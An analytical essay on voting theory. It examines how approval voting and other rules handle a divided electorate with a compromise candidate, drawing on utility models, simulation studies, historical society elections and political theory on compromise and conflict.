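When voters and candidates are placed on a single line, the best position for the winner depends on how voters' utility falls with distance. If it falls in proportion to distance, the best position is the median. Moving the winner a small step to the right helps each voter on the right and hurts each voter on the left by the same amount, so the move raises total utility as long as more voters are on the right.

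If utility falls with the square of distance, a candidate's small step towards a voter helps that voter more the further away they are. Someone six units away gains about twice as much as someone three units away. The gains and losses balance when the candidate is at the mean of the voters' positions.

Voters may also be satisfied only by a winner at their own position. The best position is then the one the most voters hold. If voters are instead satisfied by any winner within a fixed distance of their position, and approve exactly those candidates, the approval winner is the best candidate because that candidate satisfies the most voters.

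In the lopsided electorate of nineteen voters described at the start, the best position is 1 if utility is all or nothing, 2 if it falls in proportion to distance, and 3 if it falls with the square of distance. In a symmetrical electorate with one peak, the centre is best in all three cases. It is also best for any other utility that falls with distance, because such a utility can be built from all-or-nothing steps of different widths, and the centre is best for every width. People who picture voters as a bell curve therefore have little reason to ask which kind of utility voters have.

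The question matters a lot when voters form two camps, such as 60 percent around −3 and 40 percent around +3. The table gives the average distance and average squared distance from the voters to each candidate, where lower is better.

| Measure | Candidate at −3 | Candidate at −2 (median) | Candidate at 0 | Candidate at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance | 2.9 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| Average squared distance | 15.4 | 11.6 | 10.0 | 22.6 |

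Sincere voters who approved every candidate within a distance of 4 elected the candidate at 0, although the majority preferred the one at −2. That result is good for voters if the harm from a winner grows faster than the winner's distance from them, and bad if it grows in proportion to distance.

Scoring voting rules by distance therefore assumes a particular relationship between distance and utility. Mukherjee measures how far each winner is from the point with the smallest total distance to all voters. In his one-peaked electorate, that point is only 0.0006 from the mean, on scales from 0 to 1, so choosing it over the mean makes little difference. In a divided electorate, the choice matters because it assumes that utility falls in proportion to distance.

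### The value of a compromise

The electorate with 45 percent for L, 45 percent for R and 10 percent for the centrist M shows what is at stake more simply. Give each voter a utility of 1 if their own side wins. For voters in the two camps, a win for the opposite camp is worth 0, and a win for M is worth u, the number called m in the discussion of strategic voting. L and R are each one step away from the centre voters, who therefore value both at u. Averaged over all voters,

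M's utility = 0.1 + 0.9u

L's utility = 0.45 + 0.1u

and R's utility is the same as L's. M is best when 0.8u is more than 0.35, which means when u is above about 0.44.

The threshold is a little below one half because the centre voters gain from M however the camps rate M. With no centre voters, the threshold would be one half. If 20 percent of voters were in the centre, it would fall to 0.33, and if a third were, M would be best at any u above zero. The threshold rises when the camps are unequal. With 54 percent of voters for L, 10 percent for M and 36 percent for R, M is best only when u is above 0.55.

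A high u means that people would like their own programme but care most about keeping their opponents out of power. Many of Edwin Edwards's supporters in Louisiana probably felt this way when David Duke was also running, and a win for Buddy Roemer would have spared them most of what they feared. When u is low, people care only about getting their own programme. A voter who wants a region to become independent, for example, may see extra powers for its parliament as barely better than nothing.

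If M stands halfway between the camps, M is best whether utility falls in proportion to distance (u is 0.5) or to the square of distance (u is 0.75). L or R is better only if moving from a voter's own side to the middle loses more than about 56 percent of the utility lost by moving all the way to the other side.

### Which issues are which?

Kamada and Kojima (2014), in *Voter Preferences, Polarization, and Electoral Policies*, suggest that whether the middle candidate is best for voters depends on the issue. Most election models assume concave utility, where each further step from a voter's position hurts more than the last. Kamada and Kojima consider this arguably justified for economic policy, but think convex utility, where the first steps away hurt most, may fit moral or religious issues better. Someone who believes a practice is gravely wrong may find a law that allows it in some cases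 nearly as bad as one that always allows it.

In one model, two candidates compete for a polarised electorate, and voters choose partly by chance. The candidates take different positions only if voters' utility is sufficiently convex, meaning that each further step away from a voter's ideal policy matters less than the one before. When there are several issues, the candidates converge on those where utility is concave and stay apart on those where it is convex. If utility is concave on taxes and convex on questions of conscience, competition would produce compromise mostly where voters value it.

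An election for a single office decides these issues together. Suppose M is worth 0.75 to each camp on taxes and 0.25 on a moral question. If the two issues matter equally, u is 0.5 and M is narrowly best. If the moral question has more than about 62 percent of the weight, M is no longer best, even though voters would still welcome M's tax policy.

Kamada and Kojima argue from the nature of the issues. Conevska and Mutlu (2025), in *When Do Voters Stop Caring?*, instead studied the shape of voters' utility using anonymous ballot records from the 2020 American general election. They placed voters in California and Colorado on a scale by counting how often each took the Republican side on statewide ballot measures. They had about 6 million complete sets of answers from California and 2.6 million from Colorado.

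They then looked at races between two candidates of the same party, which California's top-two primary allows. If utility were concave, the voters furthest from both candidates would care most about the difference between them. Instead, the more conservative voters were, the more often they skipped a race between two Democrats and the less predictably they voted in it. Liberal voters showed the same pattern in races between two Republicans. In contests between a Democrat and a Republican, moderate voters became less indifferent as the candidates moved apart, then more indifferent as the candidates moved further still.

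Both patterns fit a curve shaped like a reversed S. Utility falls slowly near the voter's own position, then steeply, then hardly at all, so a compromise is worth a lot to voters only if it is close to them. With the bell-shaped version of the curve that Conevska and Mutlu favour, M is best in the 45/10/45 electorate if the middle is no further from each camp than about 1.2 times the distance at which utility falls fastest. At twice the distance at which utility falls fastest, u is only 0.14 and M is a poor choice. So a middle candidate might serve the same voters well when the camps are moderately far apart and badly when the gap is wide.

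The evidence for this shape is indirect. A conservative who skips a race between two Democrats may know nothing about either. Counting answers also runs into the averaging problem that makes it hard to identify moderates in surveys. The French grading experiments of 2012 came closer to measuring directly what a centrist was worth to voters, and by that measure Bayrou was almost as good for them as Hollande, the winner.

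All of this assumes that voters want different things, but they may want the same thing and disagree about how to get it. *Polarization and pandering in common interest elections* (2022) models such voters and finds that catering to centrists can lower voters' welfare. A simple case would be a town that disagrees about whether its river will flood. The town should build a high wall if it will and nothing if it won't. A wall half the necessary height costs money and keeps nobody dry, so it is never the best choice.

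### Taking turns

Two evenly matched camps will often take turns winning, so the alternative to always electing the middle candidate may be alternating between L and R. The table shows what each group of voters gets on average in the 45/10/45 electorate.

| Who governs | Left camp | Centre voters | Right camp | Average of all voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L every term | 1 | u | 0 | 0.45 + 0.1u |
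| L and R in turn | 0.5 | u | 0.5 | 0.45 + 0.1u |
| M every term | u | 1 | u | 0.1 + 0.9u |

Alternation gives the same total as letting L govern forever but shares it much more fairly. Alternation is better than M for the camps when u is below 0.5, and better overall when u is below 0.44, the same threshold as before. If the camps are unequal and L wins four terms out of five, right-wing voters average only 0.2, so M is better for them whenever u is above 0.2.

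Someone who cares most about the worst-off voters will usually prefer M. In any single term, a win for L leaves 45 percent of voters with nothing, while a win for M gives everyone at least u, so M is better whenever u is above zero. The argument is weaker over many terms if the camps really do alternate in power. When u is below one half, the worst-off voters then average u under either arrangement, though they are the 90 percent in the camps under M and the 10 percent in the centre under alternation. When u is above one half, the camps are worst off under alternation, with an average of 0.5, and M gives them more.

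So far, we have assumed that changing course does no harm. In practice, a government may cancel a railway that its predecessor half built, and firms may put off investing because they expect the next government to reverse the tax rules. If L and R swap places every term and each change makes every voter worse off by 0.1, a tenth of the difference between winning and losing, the threshold for M falls from 0.44 to 0.31. If they swap only every second term, the threshold is 0.375. But alternation may also have benefits that the table leaves out. A new government can repeal its predecessor's mistakes, voters can see what each programme does, and a middle party that never loses may have little reason to behave well.

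The nearest simulated comparison, in *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus* (2020), is between majority rules and a rule that uses chance to give each group influence in proportion to its size. Over many decisions, such a rule resembles taking turns. Average satisfaction was about 0.61 under the proportional rule and about 0.66 under majority rules, though the gap depended heavily on how the simulation generated preferences. Risk-averse voters liked the proportional rules less, which fits the idea that unpredictability itself makes voters worse off.

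### Does approval voting elect M in the right cases?

If voters follow the above-average rule, a camp voter approves M when M's value, u, exceeds the average value of the three candidates, (1 + u + 0)/3, which happens when u is above one half. The centre voters approve only M. If everyone in the camps has the same u, M gets 100 percent approval when u is above one half and 10 percent when it is below. M is the best candidate when u is at least 0.44, so sincere approval voting fails to elect the best candidate only when u is between 0.44 and 0.5, and the loss is then at most 0.05 per voter.

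This near-perfect record depends on voters within each camp valuing M similarly. An approval ballot records whether a voter values M above 0.5, but not how far above or below. Suppose 40 percent of each camp values M at 0.55 and the other 60 percent at 0. M wins with 46 percent approval to L's 45, although M's average utility is about 0.30 and L's is about 0.50. Now suppose 35 percent of each camp values M at 0.9 and the rest at 0.45. M gets only 41.5 percent approval and loses, although M's average utility is about 0.65.

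Voters who follow the leader rule elect M however small u is, because the rule does not depend on how strong their preferences are. If u is 0.1, M's average utility is 0.19 and L's is 0.46, so electing M instead of L lowers average utility by more than a quarter of the difference between winning and losing. When u is below 0.44, the stand-off in which L and R are level and nobody in the camps marks M gives voters higher average utility, even though it fails to elect the Condorcet winner.

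Smith (2006), in *The 3-candidate left-middle-right scenario*, gives an example of the same conflict. Of 43 voters, 21 much prefer L to M, 20 much prefer R to M, and 2 prefer M. M would beat either rival one on one, but Smith would be happier with L and thinks most people would agree. If each voter's utilities run from 1 to 0 as before, M is best for these voters only when u is above 0.49.

Real voters are less certain of the polls than the leader rule assumes, so the strength of their preferences can affect how they vote. *The welfare consequences of strategic behaviour under approval and plurality voting* (Lehtinen 2008) tested this by simulating elections with three candidates and 2,001 voters, each of whom had imprecise information about the other voters. Approval voting often elected the candidate with the highest total utility, whether voters approved every candidate they rated above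 average or calculated their best strategic ballot.

Lehtinen attributes the result to which second choices voters approve. In one set of simulations, most voters had a high opinion of one candidate as a second choice and a low opinion of another. About 87 percent of the voters whose second choice was the well-liked candidate approved that candidate, compared with only about 12 percent for the disliked one. Plurality voting did nearly as well when voters knew how strongly other people felt and never switched to a second choice they valued at less than 0.2, but it did much worse when voters lacked that information.

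The results were worse when voters trusted the polls almost completely. Lehtinen assumes that voters who see no chance of affecting the result mark only their favourite, so these elections came out like sincere plurality elections. In Laslier's model, equally confident voters often mark a compromise too, so the two models give different predictions for M when polls are very reliable. Lehtinen also assumes that every ranking of the three candidates is equally likely, so the simulated electorates do not contain two hostile camps with a small centre between them.

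### What simulations of voter satisfaction find

Researchers have compared voting rules in this way since at least the 1980s. In *A comparison of efficiency of multicandidate electoral systems*, Merrill (1984) judged each rule by how often it elected the Condorcet winner and how much utility its winners gave the voters. The Borda count did well, plurality voting did badly, and approval voting, runoffs and instant-runoff voting were generally in between.

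Accurate Democracy's *Different uses for voting* reproduces figures that Merrill published in 1988 for elections with five candidates. The table shows how often each voting rule elected the Condorcet winner when voters and candidates differed on two or four issues. The ranges cover several versions of the model.

| Rule | Candidates half as spread out as voters | Candidates as spread out as voters |
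|---|---|---|
| Plurality voting | 21–42% | 57–81% |
| Instant-runoff voting | 34–72% | 78–97% |
| Approval voting | 73–82% | 74–84% |
| Borda's points | 84–94% | 86–92% |
| Always electing the candidate with the highest total utility | 80–86% | 83–90% |

The last row is a useful standard for the others because even a rule that always served the voters best would miss the Condorcet winner in 10 to 20 percent of these elections. Not all of approval voting's misses are therefore mistakes. Approval voting is much steadier than instant-runoff voting, which suffers from the centre squeeze when candidates crowd together. Merrill (1985), in *A statistical model for Condorcet efficiency based on simulation*, expected many rules to elect the Condorcet winner less often in a polarised society, and found approval voting among the least sensitive to changes in the assumptions.

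Approval voting does less well in Smith's simulation, which is closer to the case of two camps. Smith puts candidates L and R at opposite ends of a line and M at one of five places between them. Camp voters' utility falls with distance, following a linear, convex or concave curve. Centre voters like M best and lean either left or right. Smith tried every way of dividing 23 voters among these groups, with at least one voter in each, which made 623,700 elections in all. Voters approve every candidate whose utility to them is above their average.

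In the next table, a score of 0 means doing no better than picking the winner at random, and 100 means always electing the candidate with the highest total utility.

| Rule | Satisfaction score | Elected the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Score voting | 95 | 95% |
| Borda's points | 81 | 89% |
| Electing the Condorcet winner | 73 | 87% |
| Instant-runoff voting | 61 | 84% |
| Approval voting | 55 | 85% |
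| Plurality voting | 30 | 76% |

Approval voting chose the best candidate slightly more often than instant-runoff voting, but its mistakes lost voters more utility. Many of these mistakes probably happen because centre voters approve a second candidate. Suppose L, M and R are the left, middle and right candidates, and there are 6 left-wing voters, 6 centre voters who lean left, 5 centre voters who lean right and 6 right-wing voters. Each voter values their favourite at 1 and their least favourite at 0, and approves every candidate they value above their average for the three. Centre voters value the nearer of L and R at 0.6, so they approve that candidate as well as M. Left-wing and right-wing voters value M at 0.5, so they approve only their favourite. L then wins with 12 approvals to 11 each for M and R, although M's total utility is 17 and L's is 9.6.

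Smith's results depend on some unusual choices. On average, half of the voters are centrists, unlike in a country with an almost empty middle. Smith campaigns for score voting, where voters give each candidate points. Smith had to make the centre voters exaggerate their scores, because honest scores would equal the voters' utilities and score voting would have been perfect by construction. The other voters report M's value honestly, which strategic voters might not do.

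*STAR Voting, equality of voice, and voter satisfaction* (Wolk, Quinn and Ogren, 2023) simulates more complicated electorates. It groups voters into clusters on several sets of issues, so two people can share a cluster on the economy but not on foreign policy. It uses the same scale, from random choice to the best possible winner. The highest scores went to a Condorcet method and to STAR, in which voters score the candidates and the two with the highest totals go to an automatic runoff. Approval voting also did notably well when voters behaved in the way that suits it best.

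The results were broadly similar when they replaced the clusters with bell-shaped electorates or random preferences, and when they changed the number of candidates. Wolk directs an organisation that promotes STAR, though Quinn began the simulations expecting a different kind of rule to do best. These scores are averages over thousands of electorates of many shapes, so a rule could do well overall and still choose badly when there are two large camps and u is low.

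*Evaluating the Properties of a First Choice Weighted Approval Voting System* (2020) cites a 2015 study by Bassi, in which an experiment with New York University students suggested that plurality voting was less open to manipulation than approval voting and produced better results for the group.

### Adding up different people's satisfaction

All these scores depend on comparing one person's utility with another's. In the 45/10/45 example, everyone's scale runs from 0 to 1, so a voter who would lose their livelihood if the other side won counts the same as one who would be mildly annoyed. If right-wing voters had twice as much at stake as everyone else, R would be the best winner until u reached 0.64, even though the two camps are the same size. Ballots don't record how much each voter has at stake, and voters asked to report it would have an incentive to exaggerate.

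Surveys don't solve the problem either. In *The relative efficiency of approval and Condorcet voting procedures*, Merrill and Tideman (1991) took voters' utilities from "feeling thermometer" ratings in American presidential election surveys from 1972 to 1984. These ratings record real opinions about real candidates, but one person's 60 may be another's 80. Giving everyone a scale of the same length is best seen as a decision to count people equally. Many democrats would defend that as fair, but it doesn't measure how much each person cares. Lehtinen reports that approval voting's good results held up under different ways of comparing voters' utilities.

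A total also doesn't show how satisfaction is distributed among voters. In *Thoughts on voting methods*, an online discussion, one participant points out that when voters divide a fixed pie, every division has the same total utility, so satisfaction scores are the same for fair and unfair divisions. In the 45/10/45 electorate, they are also the same whether L always governs or the two large sides alternate.

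## Should broad acceptance beat strong support?

Total utility can't settle who deserves to win, because it depends on how we compare one person's satisfaction with another's. Many people ask a simpler question, whether the majority's favorite won. Approval voting can elect someone else. Suppose 55 percent of voters like L best, 45 percent like R best, and all of them also approve of M. M wins with 100 percent approval to L's 55 and R's 45, although most voters preferred L and M was nobody's first choice. Plurality voting and instant-runoff voting would both have elected L.

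### When a majority loses its favourite

FairVote considers this a defect. In *Why Approval Voting is Unworkable in Contested Elections* (2011), it says this violates the "common sense definition of majority rule". It does not think the flaw alone justifies rejecting the method, because every voting method has at least one flaw of this kind. But it expects political trouble, and in *New Lessons from Problems with Approval Voting in Practice* it wonders what voters would say about such a result.

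Voters in Fargo and St. Louis have adopted approval voting, but nobody knows whether a majority's favourite has lost in either city, because approval ballots don't record first choices. If 55 voters mark both L and M, the count is the same whether they prefer L or M.

The usual reply is that the majority chose to approve M. *Score Voting, Approval Voting, and Majority Rule*, from The Center for Election Science, points out that a majority can always have its way by marking only its favourite. A majority acting together can do this, but it is hard for a narrow one. If everyone in the minority marks M, L wins only if fewer than 10 of the 55 also mark M.

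| Size of the majority | Share of it that must mark only L |
|---|---|
| 51% | more than 96% |
| 55% | more than 82% |
| 60% | more than 67% |
| 70% | more than 43% |

If good polls show L ahead, voters who prefer L and follow the leader rule will not mark M, so a majority that knows it is one should usually elect its favourite. Without polls, as in many local elections, a majority may not elect its favourite.

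Majority voters who mark M as well as L may still strongly prefer L. Someone who values L at 1, M at 0.6 and R at 0 may mark M as insurance against R, and then loses 0.4 when M beats L. So the Center can't infer, as it does, that a majority that marks M must be nearly indifferent between M and L and therefore suffers little harm. A better defence is that the other 45 percent gain more than the majority loses. If they value L at 0 and M at 0.6, each gains 0.6 when M beats L, and M has the higher total.

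A sharper objection from FairVote is that approval voting rewards voters who understand it. In an election with ten voters, seven like Jill best, three like Jack best, and none like Harry best. Five of Jill's supporters dislike Harry and can tolerate Jack, so they mark both Jill and Jack. Jack's three supporters could all tolerate Jill, but they mark only Jack, and he wins 8 to 7. If they had marked Jill too, she would have won 10 to 8.

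The example works only if Jack's supporters know that Harry has no chance and Jill's supporters don't. In a campaign with published polls, both sides would see the same figures, and Jill's lead is so large that only four of her seven supporters would have to withhold approval from Jack for her to win 7 to 6. The objection is stronger in a close race that few people follow, where one side's organisers explain the tactics and the other's don't.

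Letting broad acceptance decide an election is less objectionable when the candidates have equal strong support. In 1985 the Institute of Management Sciences sent its members a trial approval ballot along with the official one, and 85 percent of those who voted returned it. In one contest, candidate C won the official plurality vote with 835 votes to B's 827 and A's 166. Scaled up to all voters, the approval ballots put B ahead of C by 1,224 to 1,054. The researchers estimated from members' rankings of the candidates that a two-way vote between B and C would have been an exact tie. A's supporters approved B more often than C, and C's supporters approved B more often than B's supporters approved C. *An experiment in approval voting* (Fishburn and Little, 1988) reports that wherever the two ballots produced different winners, the approval winner had broader support.

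Bucklin voting counts second choices only if nobody has a majority of first choices, so broad acceptance decides the election only in that case. In the 1909 race for mayor of Grand Junction, Colorado, the two leading candidates had 34 and 26 percent of first choices. After officials added second and third choices, a candidate with 20 percent of first choices won, and one with 13 percent came second. FairVote suspects that each leader's supporters refused to rank the other leader for tactical reasons, though they may simply have disliked that candidate. Approval voting has no such majority rule, so a candidate who is the first choice of a majority can lose.

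A majority's favourite is least likely to lose under approval voting when the electorate is symmetrical with one peak. If all voters in such an electorate have the same approval radius, the candidate nearest the centre is both the majority's favourite and the most approved. But a majority's favourite can lose even when voters aren't split into two camps. In the lopsided electorate of nineteen voters, with candidates at 2 and 4, ten voters are nearer to the candidate at 2, but at a radius of 3 the candidate at 4 wins by 18 approvals to 16.

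Such clashes seem rare in the records of private societies. In *Going from Theory to Practice* (2003), Brams and Fishburn knew of only one election in which the approval winner would have lost a two-way vote, the 1999 contest for president of the Social Choice and Welfare Society, whose members study voting. The winner led by two approvals on 76 ballots, but the runner-up would have won the two-way vote by four.

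### Is the majority sometimes wrong?

The Center for Election Science also attacks the principle itself. The majority criterion requires that a candidate whom more than half of voters favour must win. The Center for Election Science's *Majority Criterion* offers what it calls a simple mathematical proof that the requirement is a mistake. It uses three candidates and these voters:

- 35 percent rank them X, Y, Z.
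- 33 percent rank them Y, Z, X.
- 32 percent rank them Z, X, Y.

Suppose X is the best winner for this electorate. If Y drops out, nobody's opinion of X or Z changes, so X should still be the best. But 65 percent of voters prefer Z to X, so a rule that respects majorities would then elect Z. The same problem arises if Y or Z is the best winner, because 67 percent prefer X to Y and 68 percent prefer Y to Z.

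The argument depends on two assumptions, that one of the three candidates is best and that this candidate stays best when another leaves the race. A defender of majority rule can deny either. With all three running, no candidate has a majority and each would lose to one of the others, so perhaps none is best. If "best" means the highest total utility, both assumptions hold, but a simpler example makes the same point. If 55 percent of voters value L at 1, the other 45 percent value L at 0, and everyone values M at 0.9, then M averages 0.9 and L only 0.55. Someone who refuses to add up utilities will accept neither example.

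Approval voting also fails the Center's own standard. With only X and Z left, a ballot that marks both has no effect, so anyone with a preference has reason to mark just one, and Z wins 65 to 35. Approval voting would meet the standard only if voters judged each candidate's acceptability the same way whoever else was running, and in the 2016 American survey they seemed to become more selective when the list grew.

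The proof also depends on a cycle, in which X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X. Cycles can't occur when voters and candidates lie on a line. In the example with 55 and 45 percent, L beats both rivals, so the proof gives no reason to prefer M.

### The lowest common denominator

Approval voting can also elect a mediocre candidate over an excellent one, because a mark for an excellent candidate counts the same as a mark for a passable one. Suppose 99 of 100 voters think Ann excellent, Bob mediocre and Cat a disaster, and one voter thinks the reverse. If everyone marks their best two, Bob wins with 100 approvals to Ann's 99. This can happen even if Ann and Bob agree on every policy, so it can happen just as easily when voters cluster around one position as when they are divided. It does depend on the 99 believing that Cat could win, since otherwise they have no reason to mark Bob.

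Vagueness could help a candidate for a similar reason. If 60 percent of voters already approve of them, making some of those voters enthusiastic adds nothing to the total, but the candidate loses an approval for each voter driven away by a clear answer. A candidate who is behind has less incentive to be vague, because they have to give new people a reason to approve.

In *Does Approval Voting Elect the Lowest Common Denominator?*, Brams and Fishburn (1988) argued that approval voting mainly stops a candidate whom a large minority loves and the majority can't stand, because centrist voters can approve more than one moderate. That explains why extremists lose, but it doesn't show whether the moderate who wins is a good choice.

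*Approval Voting in Scientific and Engineering Societies* (Brams and Fishburn, 1992) gives some evidence on whether approval voting elects lowest common denominators, as critics feared. The data came from societies of mathematicians, management scientists, statisticians and engineers. Brams and Fishburn separated "narrow" voters, who marked few names, from "wide" voters, who marked many. A lowest common denominator, whom many voters accept but few strongly support, should do well among wide voters and badly among narrow ones. In 12 of 16 elections, the winner led among both groups. In the other four, the winner did better among narrow voters.

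One of those four was the Mathematical Association of America's 1987 election. The table shows how many marks each candidate received from voters who marked one, two, three or four names.

| Candidate | One name | Two names | Three names | Four names | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 848 | 276 | 122 | 21 | 1,267 |
| C | 652 | 264 | 134 | 34 | 1,084 |
| D | 660 | 273 | 118 | 31 | 1,082 |
| B | 618 | 275 | 127 | 32 | 1,052 |
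| E | 303 | 132 | 87 | 30 | 552 |

A won because of a large lead among people who marked only one name, and came fourth among those who marked three or four. A single mark may be a sign of intense support, as Brams and Fishburn take it to be, or it may come from a member who has heard of only one candidate.

The bigger limitation is that these societies had polite campaigns and low turnout, and in most of the elections the ballots showed no ideological pattern. Brams and Fishburn accept that a moderate could win with approval from voters on the left and right, even if few voters approved only that candidate. They think this is most likely where the centre is weak. They had not seen it happen and hesitated to say whether approval voting should have that effect.

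The 45/10/45 electorate is such a case when M wins with the help of 18 voters from each camp. M comes last among the 64 voters who mark one name, with 10 votes to 27 each for L and R, but first among the 36 who mark two, all of whom mark M. This makes M a lowest common denominator by Brams and Fishburn's own test. Cara Spencer, who won the 2025 St. Louis primary, was not one, because she led both among voters who marked one name and among those who marked several.

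Other evidence suggests that a candidate can be widely acceptable without being dull. Brams and Merrill (1994), in *Would Ross Perot Have Won the 1992 Presidential Election under Approval Voting?*, used survey answers to estimate approvals for Perot, a businessman who ran as an independent with conservative views on the budget and liberal ones on abortion. They estimated that his share would have risen from 19 percent to about 42, a far bigger rise than either major candidate's. He would still have come third, behind Bill Clinton with about 55 percent and George Bush with about 49.

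Approval voting does not always favor the most widely acceptable candidate. Dartmouth College alumni used it to choose trustees, and the alumni association nominated several candidates for each seat. Critics of the college's leadership put up one candidate of their own each time and won repeatedly. FairVote believes that the critics' supporters marked one name while other alumni spread their marks across several, so candidates with intense minority support beat more acceptable ones. In 2009, alumni voted 81 to 19 percent to drop the method. The next year, a similar challenger lost a one-on-one race 70 to 30.

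In Clearer Thinking's *Voting method reform in the US* (2022), a podcast interview, Aaron Hamlin said that a candidate towards the middle need not be "some super boring candidate". He pointed to polls of the Democratic presidential primary in which Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren both did well on approval ballots. The example shows that people with bold views can win wide approval, but Sanders and Warren stood on the left of their party, so it is weak evidence about a candidate between two camps.

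Steve Randy Waldman, a blogger who supports approval voting and says he detests "centrists", argues in Interfluidity's *How to understand approval voting* that a candidate who matched most Americans' views would look nothing like a "centrist". In American politics the word usually describes people who are socially liberal and wary of taxing the rich. Waldman thinks most Americans want higher taxes on extraordinary wealth, are very liberal on reproductive rights and are less liberal on some other social causes. That is plausible issue by issue, but it is less clear that one candidate could win all these majorities, since surveys suggest that people near the average often want different things.

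### Is a pull towards the middle a bias?

Approval voting adds up marks in the same way for every candidate, so its tendency to favour moderates comes from where voters stand and how many names they mark. Some supporters of electoral reform still regard this tendency as a bias, because a rule that regularly elects M when 45 percent of voters want L and 45 percent want R seems to favour M. That criticism depends on a view of who should have won.

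Irwin Feerst, an outspoken critic of the leadership of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, claimed to represent "working engineers". In 1986 he won 35 percent of a plurality vote against two candidates whom the board had nominated, beating one and coming within 242 votes of the other. The board adopted approval voting the following year, and Feerst called it a deliberate move to undermine him. In 1988 he came last of four candidates.

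More people marked only Feerst than marked only the third-placed candidate, but that candidate beat him by more than 8,000 approvals because Feerst got far fewer from voters who marked several names. Of the voters who marked three names, 5,605 marked everyone but Feerst, and only 380 chose any other combination. Feerst was right that the rule hurt him and that the board knew it might. But the winner also led among voters who marked a single name, so it would be hard to argue that Feerst should have won.

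Defenders often answer the charge of bias by saying that government should reflect the median voter. Hamlin argues that approval voting does this better than the present system, under which policy swings "wildly back and forth" as each party undoes the other's work. This is a good argument for the middle candidate when voters form two equal camps or cluster symmetrically around a single peak.

Appealing to the median voter or to the prevention of swings is a poor argument for M in the 55/45 example. The median voter there belongs to the larger camp and prefers L, and L would win every election, so there are no swings to prevent. A defender of M has to appeal to something else, probably the 45 percent who would otherwise never get a government they can accept. That is a serious reason to elect M, but it rests on protecting a permanent minority from the median voter, whereas the median voter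 argument supports L.

### Conflict and compromise

Some political theorists doubt that democracies should aim for agreement. The best known is Chantal Mouffe, who criticized the centrist politics of the 1990s. In *The radical centre* (1998), she rejected the "third way", the attempt by parties of the left to move beyond left and right. In *Politics and Passions* (2002), she argues that conflict can't be removed from politics because people form political identities by distinguishing "us" from "them". She thinks democracy should turn enemies into adversaries, who fight each other's ideas fiercely but never question each other's right to defend them. She calls this struggle agonism.

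Mouffe thinks that voters who see no real difference between the main parties stop voting, or turn to right-wing populists and to national, religious or ethnic identities. Her argument applies most directly to a divided electorate, where the two largest groups would never hold office if M won every time. Where opinion has a single peak, candidates have reason to move to the centre under many voting rules, so approval voting adds less to the problem.

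Mouffe's explanation of populism is hard to test because she also blames globalisation, consumer culture and the collapse of communism, which happened at about the same time. Approval voting could give voters more alternatives on the ballot even while it elects M, because they can support a small party without withdrawing support from a larger one. The Green candidate's gains in the French experiment of 2012 suggest that this helps small parties. It would probably not satisfy Mouffe, since she wants the alternatives to have a chance of governing.

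In *Agonistic Democracy and Populism*, she accepts that democracy needs agreement on its institutions and basic values. Waldman wants proportional representation for the House of Representatives, so that every faction can send its strongest voices, and approval voting for offices where one person must serve everybody. This would allow open conflict in the House, though a president or governor holds powers that a faction in a legislature doesn't.

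Other theorists value compromise. Gutmann and Thompson (2013) argue in *Valuing Compromise for the Common Good* that a democracy with many competing views can't pursue the common good without it. They think the attitude that wins campaigns, standing firm and distrusting opponents, has spread into government and makes agreements harder to reach. According to WGBH's *The Spirit of Compromise*, which summarises their book, refusing to compromise favours the status quo even when that risks a crisis.

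Gutmann and Thompson's idea of compromise is too specific to be a clear argument for M. In a classic compromise, each side gives up something valuable to the other, and both end up better off. They distinguish this from finding common ground that everyone already accepts. In a HuffPost article, they warn that politicians who insist on common ground may miss any chance of compromise.

Suppose the left most wants a railway and the right most wants a tax cut. L and R could trade so that each side gets what it most wants, while M might offer half of each, which could please nobody. Electing M puts someone acceptable in charge, but a bargain needs people who can speak for each camp and persuade it to accept the terms. M may be less able to do that than L, who can at least persuade the left. Approval voting could still help indirectly if L and R campaigned less harshly to win approvals from each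 other's supporters.

Kirshner (2018) questions whether political compromise has any special value. Some people defend compromise as an expression of mutual respect between citizens, but Kirshner replies that fair bargaining and fair competition can express respect too. On that view, the 45 percent who lose to L in an honest contest have no complaint about how the others treated them, and M doesn't need to win for them to be respected.

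### Who are the kingmakers?

Waldman's most original argument is that voters who approve several candidates gain power as a group. He describes these voters as generous, because they put someone else's favourite level with their own and each give up some influence by doing so. But in a race that would be close on first choices, their extra approvals together decide who wins. Waldman thinks this is good because it gives influence to people who are willing to find common cause with others.

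In the 45/10/45 election, the 36 voters who mark two names decide the result. If just two of them dropped M, M would lose. But extra marks don't always change the result. In the mathematicians' election, the 21 percent of voters who marked more than one name cast 39 percent of the marks, but A would have won on the single-name ballots alone.

Letting voters approve several candidates does not give anyone extra votes, though it might seem unfair to people who can accept only one. A ballot affects the contest between two candidates only when it marks one of them and not the other. With three candidates, there are three such contests, and a voter affects two of them by marking either one name or two. With more candidates, a voter who marks several names can affect more contests than a voter who marks one. In a field of nine, marking one name affects 8 of the 36 contests, and marking four affects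 20.

Whether the difference is unfair depends on why someone marks one name. A voter who thinks the other candidates are equally bad loses nothing, because they have no preference among them to express. A voter who can accept only L but fears R much more than M must either mark M, whom they consider unacceptable, or have no say in whether M or R wins. The rule lets them choose, but the choice is harder for them than for someone who likes both L and M.

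The kingmakers also have less power than the name suggests. When one of two camps is easier to please, the winner can end up further from that camp's views, so its voters can decide who wins without getting what they want.

This objection matters little in a symmetrical electorate with one peak, because the centre wins as long as voters who approve many candidates and voters who approve few are spread evenly across the political spectrum. It matters more when people on one side are more willing to approve additional candidates than people on the other, as voters in the whiter wards of St. Louis were in 2021.

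## Would another rule serve a divided electorate better?

The case against electing M in the 45/10/45 election depends on whether another rule would do better. With only one office to fill, the alternatives are L and R, and electing either would leave the other's camp with nothing. Electing several representatives would let both camps win seats.

### One seat

Suppose everyone in the two camps ranks M second, and six of the ten centre voters prefer L to R. Instant-runoff voting eliminates M, and L beats R by 51 to 49. A two-round election sends L and R to the runoff, and L wins again if the same people vote. A Condorcet rule elects the candidate who would beat each of the others one-on-one, when there is one, and here that candidate is M.

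The table also includes the electorate in which the camps make up 54 and 36 percent of voters. Its approval voting results are for the case where half of each camp also marks M.

| Rule | Winner at 45/10/45 | Winner at 54/10/36 |
|---|---|---|
| Instant-runoff voting | L | L |
| Two-round runoff | L | L |
| Condorcet rule | M | L |
| Approval voting | M | M |

A Condorcet rule could satisfy critics who object to approval voting because it can override a majority, but those who object to any winner with only 10 percent of first choices need instant-runoff voting or a runoff.

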